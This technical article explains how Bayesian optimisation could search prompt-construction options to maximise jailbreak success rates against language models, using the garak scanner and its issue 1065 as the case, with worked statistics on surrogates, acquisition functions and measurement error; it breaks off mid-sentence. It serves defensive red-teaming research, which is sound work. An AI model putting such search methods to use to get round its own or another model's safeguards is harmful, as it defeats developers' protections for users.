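# Bayesian optimisation of prompt-construction options in language-model red-teaming

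## Red-teaming scanners, attack success rate and the proposal in garak

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately attacking it to learn where its safeguards fail. Testers send adversarial prompts and count how often the model does something its developer meant it to refuse. They could do part of this work with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for finding good settings when only a few trials are practical. The method would search the choices that go into building a prompt for those that maximise the failure rate, using the results so far to choose the next trial. Each trial yields a few random responses, scored by a fallible judge, so it gives only an estimate of the failure rate.

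A developer of garak, NVIDIA's open-source red-teaming scanner, has filed a request for a feature of this kind.

### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the scanner, traces the term red-teaming from warfare through cybersecurity to language models. There it means eliciting undesirable behaviour from a model by interacting with it, typically in dialogue. The model or system under test is the target. A goal is a test request that the target is supposed to refuse, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the target to comply anyway.

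The tester makes many choices when turning the goal into a prompt, such as the language, framing and formatting of the request and the number of examples to place before it. Each of these choices is an option, and one complete combination of them is a setting.

Outside testers usually have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read responses but cannot inspect the model's weights or internal calculations. Because they cannot compute which change to a prompt would help, they have to try changes and see how the model responds.

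Testing a prompt once is rarely enough, because the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one at random, adding it to the text and repeating the process. An early token can lead the whole response towards refusing or complying. How much the responses vary depends on sampling controls such as temperature, top-k and top-p, which Cohere's *Number of Generations* lists. Higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while top-k and top-p exclude the least likely ones. Each sampled response is called a generation, and developers who test their own applications already allow for the variation between generations. In an example from Mistral's *Reduce variance with multiple generations*, the software runs each task three times, scores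 each generation separately and reports the mean and standard deviation.

The same averaging gives red-teaming its standard measure. Suppose a tester has G goals, builds a prompt for each with setting s, and draws N generations per prompt. A judge, which may be a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model, marks each generation y = 1 if the attack succeeded and y = 0 if it failed. The attack success rate (ASR) of the setting is then

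$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(s)=\frac{1}{G\,N}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_{g,i}(s)$$

The hat marks this as an estimate of the rate that the tester would reach with unlimited generations, which is the rate a search should maximise. Testers commonly use ASR to grade an attack generator over all the attacks it produces. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, 2025) applies it to each attack separately, repeating the attack against a randomly seeded target to estimate its expected success, which the paper calls the attack's discoverability. An optimiser needs a similar estimate for every setting it tries.

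The formula counts every generation as an attempt, and other ways of counting give different rates. For example, if four goals get five generations each, the judge might mark 5, 2, 0 and 0 successes. The ASR by generation is then 7 out of 20, or 35%. Two of the four goals had at least one success, so ASR@5, the share of goals for which at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 50%. Both figures are correct, so an ASR means little unless its author states what counted as an attempt. There is a separate dispute over which rate a search should maximise.

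### How garak runs a test

garak stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Its designers modelled it on Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak similarly sends prompts to a language model and analyses its responses.

garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines the parts. A generator, in garak's vocabulary, is the wrapper around the target, the code that handles logins and dropped connections, passes a prompt in and hands text back. A probe builds and sends one family of adversarial prompts. Detectors are garak's judges, each looking for a single kind of failure. Buffs are optional components that alter a probe's prompts on the way to the target, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them. A harness runs the whole, and an evaluator converts the detectors' scores into pass or fail results.

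According to garak's overview of a run, the harness by default goes through the probes and looks up the detectors for each one. A standard probe turns its entire list of prompts into "attempt" objects and applies any buffs that rewrite them before it starts querying the target, according to garak's documentation of its base classes. Once the probe has finished, detectors score the responses from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit unless the user changes the threshold.

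An attempt in garak holds one prompt and all the responses to it, but the totals garak prints count individual generations. The project's front page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, gives an example result of 840/840, meaning that all 840 generations behaved acceptably. At ten generations per prompt, that would be 84 prompts.

The number of generations per prompt varies between garak runs, so anyone comparing two garak reports has to check it first. The core configuration in garak's reference documentation sets five. The default used to be ten, which still appears in that copy of the front page and in *Basic test*, a page of garak's user guide. For faster runs, garak's maintainers advise going no lower than two, since a single generation can miss transient behaviour. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* gives a default of three for NeMo Auditor, an NVIDIA microservice that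 runs garak's probes. The sample run in the 2024 paper used one.

Even with five generations per prompt, a default garak run can send 80,000 or more requests to the target, which often takes days and sometimes weeks if they are sent one at a time. To limit the total, garak has a soft cap of 256 prompts per probe, or 1,280 requests at five generations each. For a fixed number of requests, generating more responses per prompt means testing fewer prompts. The default confidence intervals on success rates also need at least 30 samples, so five responses are too few to compute one for a single prompt.

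The scores also depend on the detectors. Some search for fixed strings, and Derczynski and colleagues compare these to signature-based malware detection because each catches one known issue and misses anything new. Others are trained classifiers, which handle varied wording better. But every new model produces new forms of output, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that measuring a detector's accuracy may require fresh human labelling for each target. In the formula above, y is the detector's verdict and does not show whether harm followed.

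### What a fixed list leaves out

At the time of the 2024 paper, many of garak's built-in probes worked through their prompts in order. Derczynski and colleagues call this a set plan, and acknowledge that it makes an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of the possible inputs.

Suppose a probe has four framings, six languages, five kinds of formatting and four possible numbers of examples, which makes 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 480 settings. Testing every setting on ten goals, with five generations each, would take 24,000 requests. A list that starts from a baseline and changes one option at a time covers every individual choice in 16 settings, which takes only 800 requests. But it includes no setting in which two options differ from the baseline together. If framing B and language 3 each have no effect alone but often succeed together, the scan will miss that attack. Finding out how often real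 targets behave this way requires testing combinations of changes.

Prompt lists also become less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues note that once a prompt collection is public, developers fix the problems it exposes and its prompts may enter training data, so scores improve while the collection represents less and less of what an attacker would do now. Some developers also update deployed models from day to day, so a stored set of effective prompts only shows what worked against an earlier version.

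garak has long had some probes that adapt. The paper describes one, atkgen, in which a small language model converses with the target and tries to draw toxic text out of it. The attacking model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on dialogues in which earlier models had failed. It got some toxic output from all seven targets in the test, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, models that are now several generations old. Derczynski and colleagues set no fixed-list result beside these rates, so they leave open how much the adapting itself contributed.

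### The loop that Bayesian optimisation would add

Branke, Hutter and colleagues' report of a November 2025 research seminar, *Bayesian Optimisation*, calls the technique a core methodology for optimising expensive black-box functions. A setting's success rate fits that description because it is unknown and takes dozens of requests to estimate. The search begins by testing a few settings in the ordinary way, then repeats four steps until the budget, the total number of generations allowed, runs out. First, a statistical model called the surrogate estimates the success rate of every untested setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. Second, a rule called the acquisition function picks the next setting, weighing a high prediction against the chance to learn something. Third, the scanner builds the prompts, collects the generations and has the judge score them. Fourth, the search updates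 the surrogate with the new result. Suppose setting A has succeeded in two of five generations and setting B in none, while setting C shares A's framing but uses an untested language. The surrogate gives C a middling prediction with wide uncertainty, which can make C a better next trial than a sixth generation from A. The method saves trials only by using results from one setting to predict the success of similar ones, so it saves few if options that look similar behave differently.

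### The requests around issue 1065

The proposal for garak is issue 1065 in the project's public tracker, titled "Bayesian optimisation base class". Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on open-source projects, lists it with several related requests. All of them came from leondz, the account of the garak paper's first author, Leon Derczynski, and were open when the index recorded them.

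| Issue | Subject, from its title | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1064 | A pattern for probes that react to the target's responses or the detectors' verdicts | Same day as 1065 |
| 1065 | A base class for Bayesian optimisation | – |
| 1066 | Automatic discovery of effective languages for an existing multilingual attack | Same day |
| 1068 | A harness that orders probes by expected ASR | Same day |
| 1070 | Stopping a run when it reaches a budget of calls or tokens | About a day later |
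| 1077 | Ordering the prompts inside each probe by ASR | About five days later |

A base class, in programming, is a template from which other classes inherit, and every garak probe already inherits from one. Judging by the proposal's title, a Bayesian optimisation base class would hold the search routine in one place, so that anyone writing a new probe would only have to declare its options. A working design would also need to specify which options those are, what surrogate models them, and how many generations each setting gets, details that the title does not include.

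Issue 1064 seems to be a precondition for Bayesian optimisation in garak. A standard probe fixes its whole list of prompts before the target answers any of them, and detectors score the answers only at the end. An optimiser needs the score for one setting before it can choose the next, so scoring would have to happen inside the probe.

Language, the subject of 1066, is the only option in the group with its own request. garak's *Translation Support* explains that garak can already translate its prompts and that the user names the target's language in the configuration. An automatic search would instead choose the language based on results. However, the same page shows that many of the classifier-based detectors load English models, so a language could look effective or safe because the detector misclassifies responses in it. An optimiser cannot distinguish that error from a real difference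 in the target.

The two ordering requests use the word "bag", garak's name for its calibration configuration. Expected success would therefore presumably come from earlier calibration runs, and the order would not change with the current target's responses. This is much simpler than Bayesian optimisation, but it suits 1070, because a run that may stop early should begin with whatever has worked best before. An optimiser could also use past success rates for its first guesses.

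Within the same week or so, leondz also asked for estimates of how many prompts and tokens each probe would use (1071) and for a projected cost at the start of a run (1078). These requests are at least as much about getting more from each call as about finding stronger attacks.

Garak's current documentation lists three base classes for probes (Probe, IterativeProbe and TreeSearchProbe), none of which performs Bayesian optimisation. IterativeProbe builds its next prompt from the target's last response and can stop once a detector registers a success, with a default limit of ten calls per conversation. This is close to the title of 1064, although the documentation does not connect the two. TreeSearchProbe has parameters that include a breadth-first strategy and numerical thresholds for single generations and for tree nodes. Both can react to the target during a run, but the proposal would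 have to add a statistical model that uses results from tried settings to predict results for untried ones, which neither class includes.

### Why defenders want a search

When one setting fails, a real attacker changes something and tries again instead of stopping at the end of a list. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that even the most recent safety-aligned models of the time were not robust to such adaptive attacks. garak now includes a probe that takes its name and approach from their work, but according to garak's documentation, the probe uses cached material and does not search while it runs. It replays the results of earlier searches, and a target that withstands them may still be vulnerable to an attack fitted to its own weaknesses.

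For any attack, ignoring noise, the highest success rate on a fixed list of settings cannot exceed the highest rate over all the settings from which the list was drawn. The list therefore gives a lower bound on the true maximum, but its results don't show how far below the maximum that bound lies. A defender who relies on the list may release a model because it showed a 2% failure rate, when an untested combination of the same options would have produced 40%. Search can raise the bound without testing all 480 settings. A defender can also repeat the search after each update to the model, whereas a stored list would keep testing for weaknesses found in earlier versions.

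If the search finds a setting that beats the list, the list was too easy. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the result holds only for these options, this budget and this judge, and an attacker could use an option that the probe's author never thought of.

The same tool would also help attackers. Derczynski and colleagues discuss this risk for garak as a whole. They tell users to run it only with proper authorisation, and expect that finding and reporting weaknesses makes systems safer on balance, as it has in cybersecurity.

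The garak paper is also somewhat at odds with maximising attack success rate (ASR). It rejects the use of garak's results as a benchmark and argues that reducing security to attack success rates misses the purpose of red-teaming, which it describes as open-ended exploration. It proposes a grid with attack strategies on one axis and possible vulnerabilities on the other, where a scan should show where a target tends to fail. A search for the single highest average rate would run many of its trials around one promising spot and could leave large parts of the grid untested.

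## How Bayesian optimisation searches prompt-construction options

Write a setting as x = (x₁, …, x_D), with one entry for each option, and let p_g(x) be the probability that the judge marks a generation as a success when the tester builds the prompt for goal g with setting x. The search tries to maximise the average of these probabilities over the G goals:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}p_g(x),\qquad x^{*}\in\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}f(x)$$

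The set 𝒳 contains all permitted combinations of options. The attack success rate from a batch of generations estimates f(x). Because f averages over goals, settings that work across many goals score higher, and a setting that always succeeds on one goal in ten but never on the others scores only 0.10.

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says the method works best on continuous inputs, usually no more than 20, when the search is limited to a few hundred evaluations. Most prompt options are unordered categories, so the standard tools need some adapting.

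### Encoding the options

If four options, A, B, C and D, have 5, 4, 3 and 2 levels (the values an option can take), there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 settings.

A categorical option, such as framing, has levels with no natural order. Numbering them 1 to 5 would make the model treat level 1 as more like level 2 than level 5, without any basis. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each level its own binary digit and setting only the chosen level's digit to 1, so the example needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 digits. *Global and Preference-based Optimization with Mixed Variables using Piecewise Affine Surrogates* (2023) encodes three categorical variables with 2, 5 and 3 levels as ten binary digits, and measures the distance between two combinations by the number of digits that differ, called the Hamming distance. With one-hot codes, each changed option adds two to this distance.

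The number of examples in a prompt is an integer option whose order matters, since four examples probably work more like five than like none. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes one way to use this order. The method centres a bell curve on a value already tested and assigns each permitted whole number the area under the part of the curve around it.

A conditional option applies only when another option takes a certain value. For example, the order of the examples matters only if the prompt has examples. Suppose the 120-setting grid gains a three-level option E that applies only when D is at level 2. A flat grid would list 360 settings, but only 60 + 180 = 240 of them produce different prompts, and a search that treats all 360 as distinct could spend generations on duplicates. Branke and colleagues mention kernels built for such hierarchical spaces, and also surrogates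 made of decision trees, which handle these spaces naturally but tend to overfit.

### Predicting untested settings

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown success rates of all the settings as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution, so that learning one rate shifts the predictions for the others. The tester supplies a prior mean m, which is the rate to expect before any testing, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the rates of two settings. After n settings with measured rates r = (r₁, …, r_n), the prediction for any setting x is normal, with mean and variance

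$$\mu(x)=m+\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\eta^{2}\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-m\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma^{2}(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\eta^{2}\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The vector **k**(x) holds the covariances between x and the tested settings, **K** holds those among the tested settings, and η² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean at x moves away from m in proportion to how far the results differed from m and how closely x resembles the settings that produced them. The variance at x is its prior value minus the amount that the tests explain.

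With a single result, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the prior mean is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, roughly what 50 independent generations give at a rate of 0.40. Suppose also that each option that differs between two settings multiplies their correlation by 0.7. The scanner tests one setting and measures 0.40.

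| Setting | Correlation with the tested one | Predicted rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested setting | 1 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| One option changed | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| All four options changed | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The model's estimate for the tested setting is 0.35, lower than the observed 0.40, because a result so far above expectations is probably partly luck. The estimates for similar settings rise well above 0.10, and those for settings that have nothing in common with the tested one hardly change.

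If the correlation were zero, every untested setting would stay at 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15 whatever the scanner found, and the search would be no better than picking settings at random. A model that wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.7 does worse than one that assumes no correlation, because it makes confident predictions from irrelevant results. How similar neighbouring settings are depends on the target and the options, and theory does not predict it. Branke and colleagues name prompt optimisation as an important direction for the field, but they did not develop it in their seminar.

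In practice the search has to estimate the 0.7 from its own results. Frazier gives three ways to do this: take the kernel parameters that make the observed results most likely, do the same with a prior that penalises unreasonable values, or average the predictions over many plausible values. All three are unreliable after only a few trials. In a benchmarking exercise at the seminar, Branke and colleagues observed that these parameters often drive the early choices, and that re-estimating them too aggressively can destabilise the search.

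### Kernels for categories

The kernel behind the table gives two levels of an option covariance v when they match and c whenever they differ, a structure statisticians call compound symmetry. Several more elaborate designs reduce to it. For example, COMBO, a method described in *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022), places all the combinations on a graph where the shortest path between two of them equals their Hamming distance. Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025) point out in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression* that, without further knowledge of the graph, COMBO's kernel for each variable has the same structure.

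Compound symmetry cannot express that levels A1 and A2 are near-copies while A3 is unlike both. One-hot encoding followed by a standard continuous kernel barely improves on this. Carpintero Perez and colleagues work out the covariance that results for two different levels z and z′:

$$k(z,z')=e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\theta_z^{-2}+\theta_{z'}^{-2}\right)}$$

Each level has one parameter, θ, which controls how similar it is to the option's other levels in general. These parameters cannot represent a similarity specific to one pair of levels.

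At the other extreme, the model could learn a separate correlation for every pair of levels. An option with C levels needs C(C − 1)/2 correlations, so the example needs 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20. A scanner that has tested 20 settings would then have as many correlations to estimate as results. One compromise is to place the levels as points on a two-dimensional map and let the distance between them determine the correlation, which takes seven numbers for the five-level option. Group kernels assume that levels fall into clusters, with stronger correlations within a cluster than between clusters. When Carpintero Perez and colleagues compared the methods, group kernels clearly beat the rest on datasets with known groups. They also did best on a wider panel where the groups were unknown and the program clustered levels by the results each had produced. These were general regression datasets, but the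 idea carries over readily to an option such as language, where related languages make plausible groups.

The model must also combine its options. Adding one kernel per option makes the effects independent: as *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals* (2022) explains for a mix of categorical and continuous inputs, a sum amounts to one common trend with an offset for each category. In prompt terms, changing the framing could raise or lower the success rate, but extra examples would have to help every framing equally. Multiplying the kernels lets the effect of one option depend on another, at the price of sharing less information between settings that differ in several options. *CatBOX* (2025), written for chemistry experiments, uses a weighted mix of a sum and a product. Its kernel for the categorical part is

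$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{i=1}^{U}\ell_i\,\delta(x_i,x_i')\right)$$

where U is the number of categorical options, δ is 1 when two settings agree on option i and 0 otherwise, and the weight ℓ_i sets how much that agreement counts. A kernel has to give a valid covariance matrix for any collection of settings, or the formulas above can return negative variances. *Think Global and Act Local* (2021) proves that exponentiated kernels of this type are valid.

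### Modelling counts instead of rates

The Gaussian process above models a measured rate as the true rate plus normal noise of constant size, but the noise in a measured success rate varies with the true rate. With 50 independent generations, the standard error is about 0.07 at a true rate of 0.40 and 0.02 at 0.02. A normal model can also predict rates below zero, as the prior in the worked example does.

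Unequal noise is common elsewhere too. In *An Empirical Study of Assumptions in Bayesian Optimisation*, Cowen-Rivers, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that noise varied significantly between configurations in about two thirds of 108 machine-learning tuning tasks. In their experiments, inexact modelling assumptions, including constant noise, lowered mean performance by about 3%. They recovered much of this loss by transforming the results to be closer to a normal distribution before fitting. One of their two transformations, Box-Cox, works only on positive values, so it would fail on a red-teaming run with many zeros. The other, Yeo-Johnson, also works on zeros and negative values.

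A model of the counts themselves avoids the problem. If setting x produced s successes in n generations, the surrogate becomes

$$s\mid x\sim\mathrm{Binomial}\big(n,\,p(x)\big),\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}$$

and the Gaussian process describes z(x), which can take any value, while p(x) stays between 0 and 1. Two successes in 5 generations and 20 in 50 now carry different weight automatically, and zero successes in five no longer looks like a precise measurement of zero. The posterior has no closed formula any more, so the software has to approximate it, but with a few hundred results that costs little next to querying a language model. The binomial model does assume that every generation at a setting has the same chance of success. Goals differ in difficulty, so a fuller version would add a term for each goal.

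### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

Optuna, an open-source library for tuning parameters, offers a different surrogate called the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a Gaussian process models the probability of a result given the setting, while TPE models the probability of a setting given the result. TPE does this by comparing the options that appear among the good results with those that appear among the bad ones.

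Watanabe sets out the algorithm for minimisation. Turned round for a success rate, it runs like this:

1. Test some settings at random. Optuna's default is ten.
2. Sort all the results so far and put the top share γ in a "better" group and the rest in a "worse" group. Optuna v4.0.0 uses the top tenth, up to 25 settings.
3. Estimate how often each level of each option occurs in the two groups. Each tested setting contributes weight 1 − b to its own level and spreads b evenly over the others, where b is a smoothing parameter. A uniform component keeps every level possible.
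4. Draw candidate settings from the better group's distribution, and pick the one with the highest ratio of better-group probability to worse-group probability.
5. Test it, add the result and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For example, say the scanner has tested 40 settings, which puts 4 in the better group and 36 in the worse. Level A2 occurs in 3 of the 4 better settings and 6 of the 36 worse ones. With b = 0.2 and equal weights, including one for the uniform component, its probabilities are

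$$p_{\text{better}}(A2)=\frac{0.2+3(0.8)+1(0.05)}{5}=0.53,\qquad p_{\text{worse}}(A2)=\frac{0.2+6(0.8)+30(0.05)}{37}\approx0.18$$

which gives a ratio of about 3. A level that never occurs in the better group and ten times in the worse one gets a ratio of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a setting belongs in the better group is

$$P(\text{better}\mid x)=\frac{\gamma\,p_{\text{better}}(x)}{\gamma\,p_{\text{better}}(x)+(1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{worse}}(x)}$$

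which rises whenever the ratio rises. So TPE ranks settings by their chance of clearing a threshold, and ignores how far they might clear it. Watanabe notes that this makes it inclined to search close to what has already worked.

The original version of TPE estimates a separate distribution for each option and multiplies them. Suppose two of the better settings combine A2 with B3 and the other two combine A1 with B1. Multiplying then gives the untried pair of A2 and B1 the same probability under the better group's distribution as the pairs that worked. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) concludes that Gaussian processes do better when parameters interact strongly, because TPE does not model interactions. That holds for the original version, but a multivariate version keeps each tested combination together, and it did better on almost all of the 51 objective functions in Watanabe's tests.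 Optuna v4.0.0 leaves the multivariate version off by default, so anyone searching prompt options with that release should switch it on. If some options are conditional, the user also has to enable a grouping feature.

TPE's main weakness for red-teaming is that it uses only the ranking of measured success rates. A setting with 2 successes in 5 generations ranks the same as one with 20 in 50, and a setting that scored well by luck can enter the better group as easily as one with a high underlying rate.

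### Choosing the next setting

An acquisition function uses the Gaussian process's predictions to choose which setting to test next. Suppose the scanner has tested 20 of the 120 settings, the best rate so far is 0.40, and three of the untested settings, P, Q and R, have the predictions below.

| Setting | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.40 | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) |
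|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.38 | 0.05 | 34% | 0.012 | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.023 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.40 |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the current best f⁺, counting any shortfall as zero. For a normal prediction it has a closed form, which Frazier derives:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\mu-f^{+})\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-f^{+}}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu-f^{+}}{\sigma}\right)$$

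Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. For Q, μ − f⁺ is −0.10 and the ratio is −0.67, so the expected improvement is −0.10 × 0.252 + 0.15 × 0.319 ≈ 0.023. That is about twice the figure for P, so the scanner tests Q next, even though P has the higher predicted rate and the better chance of beating 0.40. An improvement from Q is less likely but would average 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for P. A rule that maximised only the chance of improvement would choose P, which is the kind of low-risk choice that TPE tends to make.

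The upper confidence bound scores each setting by μ + κσ, an optimistic estimate of its rate, where the tester chooses κ. With κ = 2 it also picks Q, but in this example it would pick P if κ were below 0.8.

Thompson sampling picks the next setting using a random draw instead of a score. The program draws one complete set of success rates from the surrogate's distribution and tests the setting with the highest rate. If only P and Q are compared and their draws are treated as independent, Q would have the higher rate about 31% of the time. Over many rounds, the search mostly tests the settings predicted to do best, but it keeps returning to others that could still turn out to be the best.

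These rules can disagree badly. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found tuning tasks where the value one rule rated best was a poor choice according to another. The right rule for a scan depends partly on the budget. Branke and colleagues report that, in an informal poll at their seminar, experts overwhelmingly agreed that a searcher should favour uncertain settings more when plenty of budget remains than when little does. With little left, it may be better to stick with high predicted means. A tester can make this shift by lowering κ as the generations run out, but the simplest form of expected improvement has no parameter to adjust.

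With 120 settings, the program can find the maximum of the acquisition function by scoring every untested setting. This maximum is hard to find in large continuous spaces, and much of the practical advice on Bayesian optimisation is about how to do so.

Frazier's derivation of expected improvement also assumes exact measurements. Here the 0.40 is an estimate, and if it is too high, the formula undervalues every candidate. Acquisition functions designed for noisy measurements don't treat that estimate as exact. The knowledge gradient, for example, scores a trial by the expected increase in the highest predicted mean anywhere in the grid. For the same reason, at the end of a run the scanner should report the tested setting with the highest predicted rate instead of the one with the highest measured rate.

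### Where the search struggles

Against a well-defended target, nearly all settings may score zero. If only 3 of the 120 ever succeed, an opening round of 20 random settings misses all three 58% of the time. Even when a setting with a true success rate of 2% is tested, 50 independent generations produce no success more than a third of the time. After a round of zeros, a Gaussian process predicts about the same low rate everywhere, so its acquisition function can only favour settings unlike those already tested. This spreads out the trials sensibly, but maximising Hamming distance from tested settings would do much the same without a surrogate. TPE does worse, because with one success in 40 trials, its better group of four must include three arbitrarily chosen failures, whose options it then treats as promising.

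In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) fit their surrogate to a classifier's continuous score instead of a pass or fail. A graded score can guide the search by distinguishing near-misses from other unsuccessful attempts, provided that the near-misses lie close to real failures. Otherwise, the search will move towards weaker refusals.

Strong interactions between options cause a different problem, because they increase how many numbers are needed to describe the grid. Describing all 120 success rates in the example grid takes 120 numbers: 1 for the average, 10 for the separate effects of the options, 35 for effects of pairs, 50 for effects of threes and 24 for effects that need all four. If only the separate effects matter, 11 numbers describe the whole grid, and 20 or 30 well-chosen trials could locate the best setting. Including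 pair effects raises the count to 46. If success depends on one exact combination of all four options, no number of trials at other settings will point to it. A kernel that permits interactions lets the surrogate represent them once they appear in the trial data, but the surrogate cannot predict an interaction from settings in which it never occurred.

More options also make the space harder to model. Twenty options with four levels each give about a trillion settings, and two random settings differ in 15 options on average, rarely in fewer than 11. If each changed option multiplies the correlation between two settings' results by 0.7, 15 changes reduce it to about 0.005, so one result is almost useless for predicting a typical untested setting. Branke and colleagues describe the same effect in continuous spaces, where distances become nearly equal and the surrogate stops guiding the search.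 The usual remedy is to search only near the best settings found so far, which mostly means giving up on finding the global maximum.

Bayesian optimisation may not be worth the trouble when there are few settings. Testing all 120 settings on ten goals with five generations each takes 6,000 requests, less than a tenth of a default garak run. This gives the tester a measured rate for every setting without assuming that similar settings perform similarly. A surrogate is more useful when there are thousands of settings, each response needs an expensive judge, or the tester wants to repeat the scan after every update to the target.

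Bayesian optimisation can have only a modest advantage over random search, even on problems that suit it. On 108 tuning tasks run by Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, the best of four existing optimisers improved the mean normalised score by about 6% over random search, with 128 evaluations per run. In a seminar exercise by Branke and colleagues, differences between configurations were often within statistical noise. Neither test involved prompts, but both suggest that a red-teaming search should beat random sampling with the same number of evaluations before anyone credits the surrogate model for its results.

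### One best setting or many failures

The search described so far aims to find a single x*, so once the scanner finds a setting with a high rate, it uses much of the remaining budget on the ten settings that differ from it by one option. This is fine if the tester wants to measure the worst case. A developer who needs to fix the target would often learn more from five unrelated settings with rates of 0.30 than from one with a rate of 0.45 and its near-copies.

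Finding many failures requires a different objective, which is to collect as many settings as possible that differ from one another and have f(x) above some threshold. The surrogate can stay the same, but the acquisition function has to change. Lee and colleagues, for example, subtract a penalty for similarity to the failures already found. A simpler approach would be to split the budget and run a separate search within each level of A, which guarantees five different starting points. Each search would then cover 24 settings, and would not use results from the other four unless they all shared one surrogate.

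## How far a measured success rate can be trusted

A search can only compare measured rates, and each may be far from the true rate. If a setting succeeds in 3 of 10 generations, its measured rate is 0.30, but its true rate could easily be 0.15 or 0.50. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define first, including which population the goals come from and how the target is configured. More generations reduce random error but not systematic error, such as that from a judge that always misclassifies the same kind of response.

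### The error in a single rate

Suppose a tester collects n generations, each with the same independent chance p of success. This holds for repeated generations on one goal, or when every generation uses a new goal drawn at random. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the measured rate, its typical distance from p, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

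If the true success rate is 0.30, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.145 with 10 generations and 0.065 with 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many generations.

The textbook 95% interval puts the measured rate into this formula and extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for evaluations with many independent questions, but it fails with few. After 1 success in 10, it runs from −9% to 29%. After no successes in 10, it has zero width, although ten failures don't prove that the setting never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, or a Bayesian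 interval from a beta distribution. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and 19% to 44% for 15 in 50.

The tester needs an upper bound on the success rate of a setting that has never succeeded. A setting with true success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten generations, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%, with one-sided 95% confidence. Fifty failures lower the bound to about 6%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. A short test against a well-defended target therefore can't distinguish a setting that never works from one that works one time in five.

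### Telling two settings apart

If one setting has a true rate of 0.30 and another 0.40, and each gets 10 independent generations, the worse setting scores higher 24% of the time and the two tie another 17% of the time. The number of generations that each setting needs for a reliable comparison is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^{2}\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^{2}}$$

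The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For success rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or roughly 350 generations per setting. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses the same kind of approximation for its power calculations.

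With 50 generations per setting, a tester could reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.30 only from one of about 0.57 or higher. Giving all 120 settings in the earlier example grid 350 generations each would take 42,000 requests, about half of a default garak run. A search can drop clearly poor settings early, so it doesn't need 350 generations for every setting, but it does need them for the leading settings if their order matters.

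Freenor used a related formula to set the number of attacks at 384, the most trials needed to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Freenor chose 50 repeats per attack mainly to save computation, and further repeats changed the estimates very little. But the 5-point margin applies to the average over all the attacks. For a single attack with a true rate near 0.50, 50 repeats leave a margin of about 14 points, which is narrow enough to separate weak attacks from strong ones but too wide to rank attacks of similar strength.

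### Goals and generations

A scan usually has several goals and several generations for each, and the goals differ in difficulty. Let k be the number of goals, drawn at random from some larger population, and m the number of generations per goal. If p is the success probability for a goal, the variance of the measured rate is

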